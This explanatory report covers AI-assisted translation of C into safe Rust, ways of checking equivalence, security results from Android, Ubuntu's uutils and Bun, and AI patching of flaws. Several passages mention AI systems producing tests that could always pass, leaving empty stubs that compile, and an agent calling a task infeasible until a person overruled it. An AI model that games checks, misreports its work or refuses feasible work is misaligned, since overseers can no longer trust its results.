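Unlike fuzzing, translating C into a memory-safe language such as Rust removes the whole class of memory flaws. Cost used to be the obstacle. Wallach cites an industry estimate of $1 trillion to rewrite a billion lines, or $1,000 a line. AI models can now produce a first translation for a few cents a line, and the hard part is showing that the new program still does what the old one did.

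### Ownership and borrowing

A C program can use any address at any time, whether or not the memory there still holds what the programmer expects. Rust prevents this with rules about which part of a program is responsible for each piece of data.

Every value has exactly one owner, usually a variable. When the owner goes out of scope, for example because its function ends, the program frees the memory automatically, so the programmer can't free it twice by mistake. Assigning the value to another variable, or passing it to a function, moves the ownership there, and the compiler rejects any later use of the old name. (Rust copies simple values such as numbers instead.)

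Code that only needs a value briefly can borrow it through a reference, which must not outlive the value. A value can have many read-only references at once or a single reference that can change it, but not both. This program breaks the rules:

```rust
let numbers = vec![10, 20, 30];
let first = &numbers[0];
drop(numbers);
println!("{}", first);
```

The second line borrows the first number in a list, the third frees the list, and the fourth tries to print the borrowed number. The equivalent C program would compile, but it has a use-after-free bug and might print whatever now occupies that memory. Rust's compiler rejects the Rust version. It would also reject it if the third line instead added a number to the list, because a growing list may have to move in memory, leaving `first` pointing to the old location.

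The compiler usually can't predict which position in an array a program will access, so Rust checks positions while the program runs. If a position is out of range, the program panics, which means it stops in a controlled way instead of reading or overwriting other data. An attacker who triggers a panic might still shut down a service, but can't use the panic to copy a secret key out of memory.

Some code can't follow these rules, because it has to control hardware, call a C library or build an unusual data structure. Inside a block marked `unsafe`, a programmer can follow a raw pointer (a bare address with no guarantee that it's valid), call functions that the compiler can't check, and change global variables. The other rules still apply there, but the programmer must make sure these operations are sound. Even a program with no unsafe blocks of its own relies on those in Rust's standard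 library, and *Memory Safety Bugs in Rust Standard Library* (Bae, 2026) reports several flaws there.

### A literal translation and a safe one

The C function `read_at` from the earlier proof example takes an array's address `a`, its length `n` and a position `i`. It returns `a[i]` if `i < n` and 0 otherwise.

The tool c2rust translates C by fixed rules, without AI. Its version looks roughly like this:

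```rust
pub unsafe extern "C" fn read_at(
    mut a: *const uint8_t,
    mut n: size_t,
    mut i: size_t,
) -> uint8_t {
    if i < n {
        return *a.offset(i as isize);
    }
    return 0 as libc::c_int as uint8_t;
}
```

The parameter `a` is a raw pointer, and the whole function is unsafe. As in C, the function relies on the caller to give the right length. A caller that has 16 bytes but passes 64 as `n` can ask for byte 40 and read memory beyond the array. Heartbleed came from trusting a stated length in the same way.

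A Rust programmer would write something like this instead:

```rust
pub fn read_at(a: &[u8], i: usize) -> u8 {
    a.get(i).copied().unwrap_or(0)
}
```

Here `&[u8]` is a slice, a reference that carries the array's length. The caller no longer states the length and so can't get it wrong. The function returns the byte at position `i` if there is one, and 0 otherwise.

The strength of c2rust is its fidelity to the original program. *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (Wang, Paulsen and colleagues, 2026) tested it on six interpreters, which are programs that run code written in another language. The output passed every test for four of them. For mujs, a JavaScript interpreter, it passed 184 of 187 tests, but 17,090 lines of C became 46,002 lines of Rust with about 5,000 raw pointers. Such code keeps most of the dangers of C and is harder to read than the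 original.

### From C to safe Rust, step by step

In June 2025, DARPA started TRACTOR (Translating All C to Rust), a program with six teams. It aims to produce translations that match the quality and style of a skilled Rust developer's code, according to DARPA's *TRACTOR*, and MIT Lincoln Laboratory evaluates the results. The teams' approaches differ a lot. Galois' *CRISP & CLEAR*, for example, describes a plan to rewrite code in small steps, using both AI and conventional program analysis, and to formally verify that the behavior stays the same.

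Intel's tool, IDEAS, uses the language model for a much narrower task. According to *IDEAS for TRACTOR* (Arvinte and Cornelius, 2026), conventional software decides what to translate next and the model only writes the code.

1. Order the code. IDEAS lists the program's symbols (its functions, data structures and global variables) and works out which depend on which. It starts with those that depend on nothing else. If several symbols depend on one another in a circle, the model has to translate them together.
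2. Translate each symbol. The model receives the C code, the Rust code of the functions it uses directly, one-line summaries of the rest, and examples of how other C code uses the symbol.
3. Forbid unsafe code. The line `#![forbid(unsafe_code)]` at the top of every Rust module makes the compiler reject any unsafe block. If the code doesn't compile, the model tries again.
4. Wrap the result. The remaining C code still expects to call a C function, so the model writes a wrapper that converts C's pointers into Rust's types and back. Wrappers often need unsafe code, and IDEAS keeps them apart from the translation.
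5. Run equivalence tests. With the wrapper in place, the program is part C and part Rust, and it should pass the same tests as before.
6. Repair. If a test fails, the model translates the symbol again from scratch. If all of them pass, IDEAS moves on to the next symbol.

When a test fails, the most recently translated symbol is the most likely cause, so the mistake is much easier to find than in a finished translation. Once everything is in Rust, IDEAS can remove the wrappers, which contain the last unsafe code. C programs can then no longer call the result, so a library that other C programs use would have to keep its wrappers.

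### Data structures and untyped pointers

Functions like `read_at` are easy. The hard decisions concern how to represent data, because Rust requires the programmer to state things that C leaves unsaid. Arvinte and Cornelius give an example from a small C library. Without two of its four fields, it looks like this:

```c
typedef struct {
    size_t length;
    void *hash_table;
} stbds_array_header;
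```

A `void *` is an untyped pointer, an address with no indication of what is stored there. In the Rust translation, the same field has the type `Option<Box<stbds_hash_index>>`. `Option` means there may be no table, `Box` means this structure owns the table and must free it, and `stbds_hash_index` is the kind of table. The C definition contains none of this information. The only clue to the kind of table is a line in another function that treats the address as a `stbds_hash_index`.

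IDEAS therefore searches the C code for functions that use the structure and shows the model the most informative ones, starting with those that handle untyped pointers. With that help, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol chose the right type in all ten attempts.

A wrong choice here can waste weeks of work by a human team or a lot of computing by an AI, because every function that uses the structure depends on it and the problem may appear only thousands of lines later. To catch mistakes early, the model also writes code that converts the structure from C to Rust and back, and a test to check that nothing is lost. But because the same model writes both, it could produce a test that always passes.

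Translation should replace some of the mechanisms in C code. In mujs, the code that handles search patterns keeps its own pool of memory so that it can free everything after an error, and it reports errors by jumping out of several nested functions at once. Rust frees memory automatically, and Rust functions usually return errors as ordinary values, so the translation needs neither mechanism, and every function that relied on them has to change.

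Wang and colleagues designed their system, Reboot, around this problem. It divides the work by program feature rather than by symbol. AI agents first strip down the C program, removing one or a few features at a time. The smallest version of mujs can only print fixed text such as "hello". The agents translate that version into Rust and then restore the features in stages, starting with arithmetic and eventually adding search patterns. They test a complete working program at every stage and can reorganize the code as they go.

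### What the translators have achieved

Arvinte and Cornelius tested IDEAS on 80 C projects from TRACTOR, each with 150 to 3,000 lines and chosen to exercise features such as untyped pointers and manual memory management. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the better of two models, 75 projects passed all their tests. The same tests apparently guided and scored the translations, which would inflate the result. But feedback from the tests made little difference for this model, since 73 projects passed without it. Feedback helped GPT-5.4 more, raising its total from 63 projects to 70.

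They also translated libgit2's example command-line program, about 112,000 lines of C from a library for the version-control system Git. The code had about 4,600 symbols, 133 of them in a single dependency cycle. Translation with Claude Opus 4.6 cost about 55 cents per symbol, or roughly $2,500 in total and just over 2 cents a line. The result compiled with no unsafe blocks.

But the translation didn't work properly. The researchers had left out the existing tests to find out how much repair a translation would need if only the compiler had checked it. `git help` ran, but `git blame`, which shows who last changed each line of a file, crashed immediately. One cause was code that compared two addresses instead of the contents stored there. The model had also left several file operations as empty stubs, which compile without errors.

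A developer working with an AI agent spent about eight hours and $6.50 in model fees repairing the program until it passed a benchmark script and `git blame` produced exactly the right output on Git's own code. That is impressively little time and money, but the two checks cover only a small part of what libgit2 does.

Many C projects lack good tests. Arvinte and Cornelius had Claude Mythos Preview write equivalence tests for 68 of the TRACTOR projects, all libraries. The tests covered 88% of branches (the alternative paths through the code) on average, for about $13 per project. They worked as well as expert-written tests for giving the translator feedback. None of these projects had more than 3,500 lines, so it is unclear how well this works on larger ones like libgit2.

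Reboot shows that such tests can miss errors. Its translations of the six interpreters contain no unsafe blocks and pass every test the agents used. Wang and colleagues then ran a second set of tests that the agents had no access to.

| Interpreter | Lines of C | Tests guiding the translation | Unseen tests passed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wren | 8,325 | 851 | 92% | $950 |
| awk | 6,332 | 279 | 79% | $714 |
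| gnu-bc | 7,525 | 134 | 79% | $463 |
| mujs | 17,090 | 187 | 75% | $958 |
| picoc | 8,486 | 154 | 70% | $971 |
| pocketpy | 23,271 | 83 | 62% | $1,782 |

The program with the most tests for its size did best, and the one with the fewest did worst. This is what one would expect if agents mostly get right whatever the tests check, but six programs are too few to establish a rule, and a single test file can contain many tests. Each translation took 28 to 90 hours and one to eleven short human interventions. In one case, an agent said that removing the unsafe code was infeasible, and the person overruled it and suggested another approach. Most of the translations ran roughly 30% to 50% slower than the original C.

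Reboot used Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is well behind current models, so a new attempt would probably do better on the unseen tests. Even with the older model, translation improved security. Wang and colleagues put 20 old vulnerabilities back into mujs before translating it, and the Rust version no longer had memory flaws such as buffer overflows and use-after-frees.

### Differential fuzzing

A fixed set of tests covers only the cases that somebody thought of. Differential fuzzing instead uses a fuzzer to generate inputs and checks whether the original program and its translation behave the same on them. Google's *Scaling Memory Safety* describes how the company's security team combined this method with AI translation to replace giflib, a C library for GIF images, with a Rust version. InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026) reports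 that the Rust version ran as fast as the original, and that such translations still need human oversight.

*Hardening Linux's C Code* (Klaus, 2026) describes a similar project at the company Runtime Verification in more detail. The team worked on a part of Linux that reads the descriptions webcams send about themselves. It had contained two serious memory flaws sixteen years apart, and attackers had used the second to unlock phones. The team copied the code out of Linux, used language models to rewrite it in safe Rust, and ran both versions on the same inputs. After they fixed one mistake in the translation, 54,019 runs produced no differences.

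Before that, the fuzzer had reported a difference that turned out not to be the translation's fault. The code calculates the size of a video frame in bytes as

bits per pixel × width × height / 8

and stores the product in 32 bits. With 32 bits per pixel, a width of 16,384 and a height of 8,192, the product is exactly 2³², which doesn't fit and wraps around to zero. The C language leaves the result of such an overflow undefined, but Linux's developers build it with a compiler setting that guarantees the wraparound. The team had compiled their copy without this setting, so their reference program behaved differently from the real one. They had compared the Rust with the wrong C.

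After the team corrected the setting, the two versions produced the same wrong result. A camera reporting those dimensions needs 512 MB for each frame, but both versions recorded the requirement as zero. Klaus found that this error could not cause a memory flaw in Linux, although it could make the video driver fail. The fuzzer could not detect the error once the versions agreed, and the team noticed it only because the earlier mismatch had drawn their attention to the calculation.

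### When the old code is the only specification

Few old programs have a written specification, so translators treat the C code as the specification. That leaves open what the new program should do where the old one is wrong. Wallach shows a tiny C program that greets the user by name and can crash if the user gives no name. The c2rust version crashes too. A handwritten translation instead prints the greeting with an empty name, which is obviously better but doesn't match the C program's behavior.

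Sometimes a translation behaves differently from the original because the C has a vulnerability. *Heimdall* (Dasu, Santra and colleagues, 2026) translated small programs that run inside the Linux kernel. One program, which records which files are in use, copied 4,096 bytes for every filename regardless of its length, so it leaked whatever kernel memory followed the name. The safe Rust version stops at the end of the name. Heimdall's equivalence check correctly reports that the two programs differ, but it can't establish which one is right. A language model makes a first judgment, and if it attributes the difference to the C, the system stops and reports a bug. The project found nine bugs in the original programs this way, and their developers have fixed eight.

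The opposite danger is accepting a translation that has introduced a mistake. *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C* (Hassnain, 2026) surveyed 34 AI translators and retested all 11 that had released runnable copies of both the C and the Rust. All 11 had released defective translations, with 160 defects in total, 93 of which caused wrong output or crashes on ordinary inputs. The translators' own checks had accepted 86 of the defective translations. For 81 of those, the released check had never compared the two programs on an input that revealed the defect.

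VERT, a system that translates code into Rust, recorded an incorrect translation as passing both a fuzzer and a model checker, a tool that examines every case up to some limit. The original function computes n(2n − 1), and the Rust version computes n². The results are the same for n = 0 and n = 1, but for n = 3 they are 15 and 9. In the released version of VERT, the model checker's test never reached the line that compares the results, and the fuzzer's command only replayed saved inputs, which hardly any of the programs had.

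Another translator, C2SaferRust, rewrote the Unix command `tail` so that `tail -c 3` printed the last three lines of a file instead of the last three bytes. A third, SACTOR, accepted a faulty poker program because it checked only whether the test program exited with an error, and the test program printed "failed" but exited normally.

Some of the defects matter little in practice. Another 54 involved malformed or extreme inputs, and in 12 cases the Rust was arguably better than the C. But when Hassnain tested the retest by planting bugs in correct translations, it caught between 20% and 91% of them, depending on the system, so more defects probably remain. Checks that compared complete outputs on suitable inputs did work, so the problem is mainly careless testing, which translators can fix.

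### Proofs of equivalence

A proof that the translation is equivalent to the original C program would cover every input, and the C program can serve as the specification, so nobody would have to write one. However, a translation proved equivalent would also have the C program's bugs.

Kim, Ryu and Hong (2026), in *C-to-Rust Translation Validation at the LLVM IR Level via AI-Assisted Refinement Proof*, present a tool, R2C2, that has AI agents write such proofs. It starts by compiling both programs into LLVM IR, an intermediate language that C and Rust compilers share, because no one has described C and Rust themselves in compatible mathematical terms. An agent then writes a proof in Rocq that the Rust program refines the C program. If Beh(P) is the set of everything program P might do, the theorem is

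Beh(Rust) ⊆ Beh(C)

A Rust translation is correct if everything it might do is something the C program might also have done. When the C program has only one possible result, the translation must produce it. The C language sets no limits on what a program does after undefined behavior, so in those cases the translation may do anything, including panic.

Kim and colleagues had GPT-6 Sol translate 519 C programs averaging 13 lines, and R2C2 proved 486 of the translations correct. It failed on 7 and reported a difference in 26, of which only 3 were real. In the other 23, the C source had undefined behavior for which the compiler had chosen a specific result, and the theorem required the Rust to match that result even though the C language does not. A person had to work this out in each case.

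One of the real mistakes would be very hard to find by testing. The C program stores the length of a text in 32 bits, so for a text of 2³² + 3 characters it records a length of 3 and processes three characters. The Rust version also allocates space for only three characters, but then tries to process the whole text and panics. In the other two mistakes, the Rust program panics when the computer runs out of memory, while the C program stores a null pointer and continues. Many developers would accept that difference.

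These results also suggest that models have become much better at translating short functions. The programs come from the same collection that VERT used in 2024. Hassnain found defects in 48 of the 305 VERT translations tested, compared with 3 of 519 here. The two studies used different methods to find mistakes, but that can hardly explain a gap this large.

A proof cost $3.05 on average, or about 23 cents per line of C. At that rate, proving the libgit2 translation would cost about $26,000. The true figure would probably be much higher, since one program with three nested loops cost $44, and R2C2 can't yet handle recursive data structures such as linked lists. People would also have to trust R2C2's models of LLVM IR and of about a hundred library functions and built-in operations.

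Dasu and colleagues avoided some of these difficulties by choosing small programs that always terminate. Heimdall runs the C and Rust versions with symbols in place of actual inputs, and a solver searches for any input that makes their results differ. It proved 109 of 115 translations equivalent, at about $3 each. The programs have up to 526 lines and are in real use, so this is the best evidence so far that such proofs can help outside the laboratory. Proving equivalence is also a much stricter test than compiling. When ordinary coding agents translated 51 of the programs without Heimdall's feedback, every translation compiled, but the solver found only 12% to 22% equivalent.

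### How far translation favors defenders

An attacker has almost no use for the translation, because it protects only people who run it. Checking the Rust against the C can help both attackers and defenders, because a mismatch can expose a flaw in the C. Two of Heimdall's nine bugs, for example, leaked addresses that help attackers break into the kernel. Anyone can make the same comparison, so maintainers should fix the C version before they publish a Rust version that lacks the flaw.

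Only a translation into safe Rust removes memory flaws as a class. The output of c2rust doesn't remove them, so calling it a move to a memory-safe language would be misleading.

A translation takes longer than a patch to protect users. Maintainers have to trust the new code enough to drop the old, and users then have to install it, though only once rather than for every flaw. Wrappers shorten the process because C programs can keep calling a translated library without being changed.

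Outsiders can now produce a rewrite that maintainers never asked for. *Actual curl rewrites in rust* (Stenberg, 2026) describes two Rust versions of Stenberg's data-transfer tool, curl, that appeared in the autumn, one of them reportedly made by AI agents for $8,600. Stenberg points out that the agents had thousands of tests and very thorough documentation, and that writing the code once "was never the big deal". Someone also has to maintain it for years. A rewrite goes more smoothly when the maintainers want it, as at Bun (2026), a JavaScript toolkit owned by Anthropic. Bun's own developers moved it from the language Zig to Rust, largely with Claude.

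Most organizations can now afford the model fees. Time is scarcer, since someone who knows the program has to decide which differences between the C and Rust versions matter, and a small open-source project may have nobody who also knows Rust. Outside funding could help, and IFP proposes a "Great Refactor" of widely used libraries that lack resources.

It would make sense to translate parsers first, since they are the code that reads files and messages from outside. Wallach says hand-written parsers arguably account for 80% of known vulnerabilities in C and C++. He gives no source for the figure, but parsers do handle whatever an attacker sends, and they are often small enough to test thoroughly. After that, attackers would have to look for logic flaws, which a faithful translation copies, or for mistakes in the unsafe code that remains.

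## What happens to flaws after a memory-safe rewrite

Tests can show whether a translation behaves like the original, but learning how many vulnerabilities it has takes years of use. The longest record comes from Android, where Google's engineers have been writing Rust by hand for several years. The record for AI-written Rust starts in 2026 and mostly concerns one program, Bun.

### Android

Android had 223 memory-safety vulnerabilities in 2019 and fewer than 50 in 2024 (The Hacker News, 2025). *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that in 2025 these vulnerabilities made up less than 20% of Android's total for the first time.

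Google has found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines. Its historical figure for C and C++ is about 1,000 per million. One flaw is a tiny sample, but if flaws turn up at random, the true rate for Rust is unlikely to exceed about 1.1 per million lines, which would still be about 900 times lower. People have also had much longer to search the C and C++ code, which exaggerates the gap a little. Google (2022) gave a similar density for "many" C and C++ components, such as those that handle media, so the average for all of Android's C and C++ may be lower. Neither problem could plausibly explain a gap this large.

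The one flaw was a buffer overflow in unsafe code in CrabbyAVIF, an image library, and Google fixed it before any public release. About 4% of Android's Rust, or roughly 200,000 lines, is in unsafe blocks. If those lines were as error-prone as C, they should contain about 200 memory flaws. Vander Stoep suggests that unsafe blocks have fewer flaws than that because Rust keeps most of its checks on there and reviewers look at them more carefully.

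It is less clear how much of the overall decline in Android's memory flaws is due to Rust. The number of flaws had fallen by more than three quarters by 2024, but Google was still adding far more C++ than Rust to its own Android code through 2022, and Rust only edged ahead in 2025. The aging of the old C++ and the use of Java and Kotlin, which are also memory-safe, probably account for some of the decline.

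### Why new code matters most

Google concentrated on writing new Android code in memory-safe languages instead of trying to convert all of the old code, because recent code tends to have more flaws than code that people have tested and repaired for years.

An example with invented numbers shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose developers add the same amount of C every year for 20 years. Each year's code starts with 100 memory flaws, and every year people fix a quarter of those that remain. This year's code then has 100 flaws, last year's has 75 and the code from the year before has 56. The whole program has about 399 flaws, and 273 of them are in the code from the last four years, a fifth of the program.

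If the developers translate everything older than four years, they convert 80% of the program and remove about 125 flaws. If they instead leave the old code alone and write all new code in Rust, ordinary repairs reduce the number of remaining flaws to about 126 within four years. This removes more than twice as many flaws as translation does, but the developers have to wait for the repairs.

This suggests writing new code in Rust first, then translating code that is recent or especially exposed to attackers, and leaving mass translation of old, stable code for last. Google has taken the second step in Chromium by replacing the parsers for PNG images, JSON data and web fonts with Rust versions.

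AI weakens the case for waiting, though. The flaws left in old code are the ones people failed to find, and AI tools are now finding some of them, including the OpenSSL flaw more than 25 years old. Old code may therefore be more dangerous than its record suggests. Translation also now takes little enough effort to be worthwhile even if it removes few flaws per line. Google's approach does little for a library nobody maintains, because such a library gets neither new code nor repairs.

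### Ubuntu's command-line tools

Replacing mature C code can make security worse for a while. GNU coreutils, which is written in C, provides basic Linux commands such as `ls` and `rm`. Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux, replaced it with a Rust version called uutils as the default in release 25.10. Experienced developers wrote uutils as a new implementation, not an AI translation.

Canonical, which publishes Ubuntu, hired the security company Zellic to audit the new tools before releasing a version it would support for years. According to Ubuntu's *An update on rust-coreutils*, Zellic reported 113 issues in two rounds between December 2025 and March 2026. Of the 73 issues from the first round, 7 were critical, 11 high, 29 medium and 26 low (Coopersmith, 2026, *Security audit of rust-coreutils*).

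*uutils coreutils CVEs* (Funk, 2026) reproduces the descriptions of all 44 security advisories that Canonical published. None describes a memory-safety flaw, but twelve describe race conditions, in which an attacker changes something between two steps of a command. For example, `install` deleted an existing file and then created a new one with the same name. Between those steps, an attacker could put a link there to the system's password file, and an administrator running `install` would overwrite the password file.

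Another five came from assuming that filenames or data were valid Unicode, which Linux doesn't require. The `comm` command, which compares files, silently replaced any bytes that weren't valid. Other flaws were simple logic mistakes. `rm` blocked deletion of the current directory if the user typed `.` but deleted its contents if the user typed `./`. `chmod -R`, which changes permissions on many files, reported success whenever it succeeded on the last file, even if it had failed on earlier ones.

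corrode's *Bugs Rust Won't Catch* rates a flaw in `chroot` as the worst. This command confines a program to one part of the file system. The Rust version entered that part first and then looked up which user should run the program, and the lookup could load code from files that an attacker had planted there. The code would run with full administrator rights. GNU's version looks up the user first.

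The GNU tools' developers made small decisions like this over four decades, and someone rewriting the tools can easily miss them. Choosing Rust may even have contributed to the races. corrode notes that Rust's most convenient file functions take a file name and look it up again on every call, while C programmers more naturally keep working with a file they have already opened.

The GNU tools still have memory flaws, and corrode lists nine since 2021. NixOS, another version of Linux, tracks a July 2026 advisory about an overflow in `unexpand`, which converts spaces to tabs. But several of the nine look minor, such as one that reads one byte too many under an extreme setting. When Ubuntu first switched to the Rust tools, they were probably less secure than the GNU tools they replaced.

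That should improve, because developers can fix the flaws found in the audit once, whereas any change to the C code can introduce another memory flaw. Canonical kept the GNU versions of `cp`, `mv` and `rm` in Ubuntu 26.04 because of the races. *Ubuntu 26.10 completes transition to Rust-based coreutils* (Holwerda, 2026) reports that the uutils developers have since fixed the races, and Ubuntu 26.10 uses the Rust versions of all three. Funk, who works on the GNU tools, found three of the published flaws still in an up-to-date copy of 26.04.

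### Bun

Bun, Anthropic's JavaScript toolkit, is the largest test so far of an AI rewrite. Its developers originally wrote it in Zig, which, like C, leaves memory management to the programmer. Before the rewrite, they ran their tests with AddressSanitizer on every change and fuzzed Bun continuously, but use-after-free bugs kept appearing.

In May 2026, Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, had up to 64 copies of Claude translate 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust in 11 days. According to Bun, he first spent about three hours working out with Claude how to express the program's usual patterns in Rust. Agents then worked out how long each piece of data had to stay in memory, since Rust requires this information and Zig doesn't record it. After a trial on three files, they translated all 1,448. For each file, one agent wrote the Rust, two others looked for mistakes and a fourth fixed them. The reviewers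 saw only the new code, not the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume it was wrong.

In one mistake they caught, Bun handed a block of memory to a C library, and Rust automatically freed the block while the library was still using it. The library would then have freed it a second time. The code compiled because Rust's compiler can't check what a C library does with an address.

Bun's tests contain about a million checks and are written in TypeScript, so they could run unchanged on the Rust version. That version passed all of them on six platforms, with none removed or skipped, according to a Russian news summary, *Bun завершил перенос с Zig на Rust* (2026). The model fees would have been about $165,000 at public prices, or 31 cents per line of Zig. Sumner estimates that three developers would have needed about a year to do the work by hand.

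Even so, Bun's developers found 19 regressions, where something that used to work had stopped working, and say they have fixed them all. They say the new version also fixes 128 bugs from the last Zig release, and that after the switch they ran 11 rounds of AI security review and added continuous fuzzing of the parsers. Willison (2026) found the Rust version inside Claude Code in July, so it was running on millions of devices before its first stable release on August 20.

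The defect rate after the rewrite is hard to work out because the published totals of fixed issues mix old bugs with new ones. *Bun 1.4* (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026) counts over 2,900 issues fixed since version 1.3, and *Bun v1.4.3* (Sumner, 2026) lists another 166 in October. A Japanese developer's account of upgrading, エンジニアノート's *【JS・フロントエンド】Bun 1.3→1.4 移行ログ* (2026), describes four changes that broke existing projects. All four were easy to work around, and at least some were probably deliberate, since the release notes list incompatible changes.

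None of these accounts compares the number of memory flaws before and after the rewrite, so Bun's results can't be compared with Android's. Most of the favorable evidence comes from Bun's team, who work for Anthropic. Zig's creator argues in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (Kelley, 2026) that Bun's main problem was the quality of its code. If he is right, some of the improvement may come from the intensive review rather than from Rust.

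The rewrite also left 27,000 lines, about 4% of the new code, in unsafe blocks. Android has the same share, but its engineers wrote their unsafe code for Rust, while Bun's agents carried over patterns from Zig. Bun still contains its own C++ code and large C and C++ libraries, including its JavaScript engine.

### Which flaws survive translation

Farrukh, Coskun and colleagues (2026), in *SafeTrans*, looked directly at what happens to existing flaws when AI translates C into Rust. They took 2,653 small C programs that people had written for programming contests and used a model checker to find 10,375 potential vulnerabilities in them. Six language models then translated the programs. The most common kinds of flaw were:

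| Flaw in the C program | Number found | In the Rust translation |
|---|---|---|
| Access outside a buffer or array | 6,209 | Safe Rust stops the program |
| Arithmetic overflow | 2,859 | Often persists |
| Use of a null pointer | 753 | Can persist in unsafe code |
| Division by zero | 196 | Rust stops the program |

By default, Rust checks for arithmetic overflow, such as the wraparound in the webcam code, in the builds developers use for testing but not in the faster builds users receive. Programmers can add a check to a particular calculation, but only 0.15% of the correct translations contained any such check.

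Integer overflows are usually less dangerous in safe Rust than in C. GNU's `unexpand` multiplies two numbers to decide how much memory to reserve. If the product wraps around, the program reserves too little and then writes past the end of the buffer. A safe Rust version with the same mistake would also reserve too little, but it would stop at the first write outside the buffer. An overflow can still do harm if the wrong number is a price or an account balance, or if unsafe code relies on it.

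In the null-pointer example that Farrukh and colleagues describe, GPT-4o introduced a new bug during translation. It mistranslated a loop that should have counted down, so the Rust loop never ran. This left a table entry empty, and unsafe code later crashed when it tried to use that entry.

Automated tools found no memory flaws in any of the translations, but the researchers manually checked only for overflows and null pointers, and they don't say what share of these flaws persisted. The six models they tested are also old. The best, GPT-4o, translated only 80% of the programs correctly even after repeated repairs, and current models would do much better. But a better translator won't necessarily remove overflows, because a faithful translation keeps the original arithmetic.

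### Crashes, dependencies and unfamiliar code

A panic is usually better than corrupted memory, but it can still cause a serious outage. Wallach gives the example of Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites and had an outage in November 2025 because a Rust program assumed that a value was present when it wasn't. In the Ubuntu tools, a single filename that wasn't valid Unicode could crash `sort`, and any nightly job that depended on `sort` would fail.

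Rust programs also tend to use many small outside libraries, and an attacker who can no longer find a buffer overflow might try to slip malicious code into one of them. A user on Ubuntu's forum counted 523 packages in uutils' dependency file and asked whether anyone had audited them. No one in the discussion said that they had. According to its report, Zellic did not evaluate how the software is built and packaged.

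When AI writes the code, there may also be no one who understands the program. Sumner asked for a nearly literal translation partly so that his team would recognize the code. This makes it easier for them to maintain, but it leaves more unsafe code than a redesign would. The team plans to reduce the unsafe code gradually.

The larger problem may be how fast the code now changes. Lockwood's *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?* (2026) counted 1,277 open proposals from Bun's coding bot on July 9 and 2,475 on July 27. By August, Piirainen's *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good* counted 15,800 changes from the bot in a month, compared with 790 from Sumner. No small team can read that much code closely, so Bun's security now depends heavily on its tests and AI reviewers.

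### Protecting C without rewriting it

Some defenses make memory flaws harder to exploit without changing the C code. A sandbox restricts what a program can do, so an attacker who takes over the program can't easily reach the rest of the computer. Wallach points out that Chrome uses sandboxes and still has security problems. A sandbox can't protect secrets that the program needs. It would not have stopped Heartbleed, because the stolen keys were in the web server's own memory.

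A hardened memory allocator is another low-effort option. Android's, called Scudo, puts inaccessible areas around large blocks of memory, so a program crashes if it runs past the end of a block. According to Vander Stoep, this would have made the flaw in CrabbyAVIF impossible to exploit. It works for C as well as Rust.

Memory tagging does something similar in hardware. The processor gives each block of memory a 4-bit tag and stores the same tag in pointers to that block. If a program uses a pointer whose tag doesn't match, the processor stops the program. If the 16 possible tags are assigned at random, a stray pointer has a 1 in 16 chance of matching. An attacker who can keep trying will eventually get through, but most attempts will cause a crash that defenders may notice. CHERI, a more thorough design, stores the limits of each block in the pointer itself, so its bounds checks don't depend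 on chance.

Apple now includes memory tagging in the iPhone 17 and in Macs with its M5 chip. Memory tagging protects programs that nobody will rewrite, and it avoids the risk that a new version will lose decades of small fixes. But it doesn't protect the machines already in use, which Wallach calls "legacy computers". These included many of the printers and firewalls that stayed vulnerable to Heartbleed.

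The main argument for sandboxes and tagging used to be that they cost less than a rewrite. At Bun's 31 cents a line, the model fees for rewriting a billion lines would be about $310 million, far less than the $1 trillion that Wallach cites. However, few old programs have tests as good as Bun's, and writing those tests would cost extra. The better argument now is that sandboxes and tagging don't change the program's behavior, so they suit old, stable C that few people understand, at least until someone can check a translation thoroughly.

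## Writing patches and getting them installed

Most software won't have a proof or a memory-safe rewrite for years, and in the meantime its users depend on patches. AI agents can now write a patch in under an hour, but it may stop one attack without removing the flaw. Even a correct patch protects users only after a maintainer accepts it and they install it.

### How an AI system repairs a flaw

A flaw in Kamailio, an open-source server for internet phone calls, shows why the right repair can be hard to find. Google's OSS-Fuzz discovered an input that made Kamailio read past the end of a block of memory. Two lines were in the wrong order. With simpler names, they were:

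```c
text->start = last_space;
text->length -= last_space - text->start + 1;
```

To skip a name at the beginning of some text, Kamailio had to move the start forward and reduce the recorded length by the same amount. But after the first line runs, `start` equals `last_space`, so the second line subtracts only 1, however long the name is. If the start moves forward 20 bytes, Kamailio treats the 19 bytes after the real end as part of the text. The developers swapped the two lines and corrected a related check.

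Zhang, Wang and colleagues use this flaw to explain their repair agent, CodeRover-S, in *Fixing Security Vulnerabilities with Agentic AI in OSS-Fuzz*. The agent does the first four of these steps, and the researchers did the last by hand.

1. Reproduce the failure. The agent starts with an input that crashes the program and a report from AddressSanitizer, which gives the type of error and the functions that were active at the time.
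2. Locate the cause. Kamailio crashed in a search function. The faulty function had already finished, so it wasn't in the report. CodeRover-S therefore records every function that the program enters on the crashing input and gives the model the whole list.
3. Propose a change. The model reads the suspicious functions and writes a patch. It also receives a list of the available variables, because models sometimes invent variables and the patch then doesn't compile.
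4. Test the patch. The agent compiles the patched program and reruns the crashing input. If the program still crashes, the model gets a summary of what it has tried and looks elsewhere. Many systems also run the project's regression tests, which check that existing features still work.
5. Check that the flaw is gone. Somebody has to work out whether a different input could still trigger it.

The last step is the hardest to automate. A patch that made Kamailio's search function stop early might pass the fourth step, but the recorded length would still be wrong, and another function could rely on it. Zhang and colleagues call a patch "plausible" if it compiles and stops the original crash, and correct only if it fixes the underlying flaw.

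### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge tested whether software could find and repair flaws with no human help. For the final, in August 2025, the organizers planted 63 flaws in real open-source programs written in C and Java. A patch counted only if the program still compiled, passed its regression tests and no longer crashed on any input the teams had found for that flaw. As *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain* points out, these inputs included ones found by rival teams, so a patch that blocked only a team's own input could fail. A valid patch earned up to six points, and a proof that a flaw existed earned up to two.

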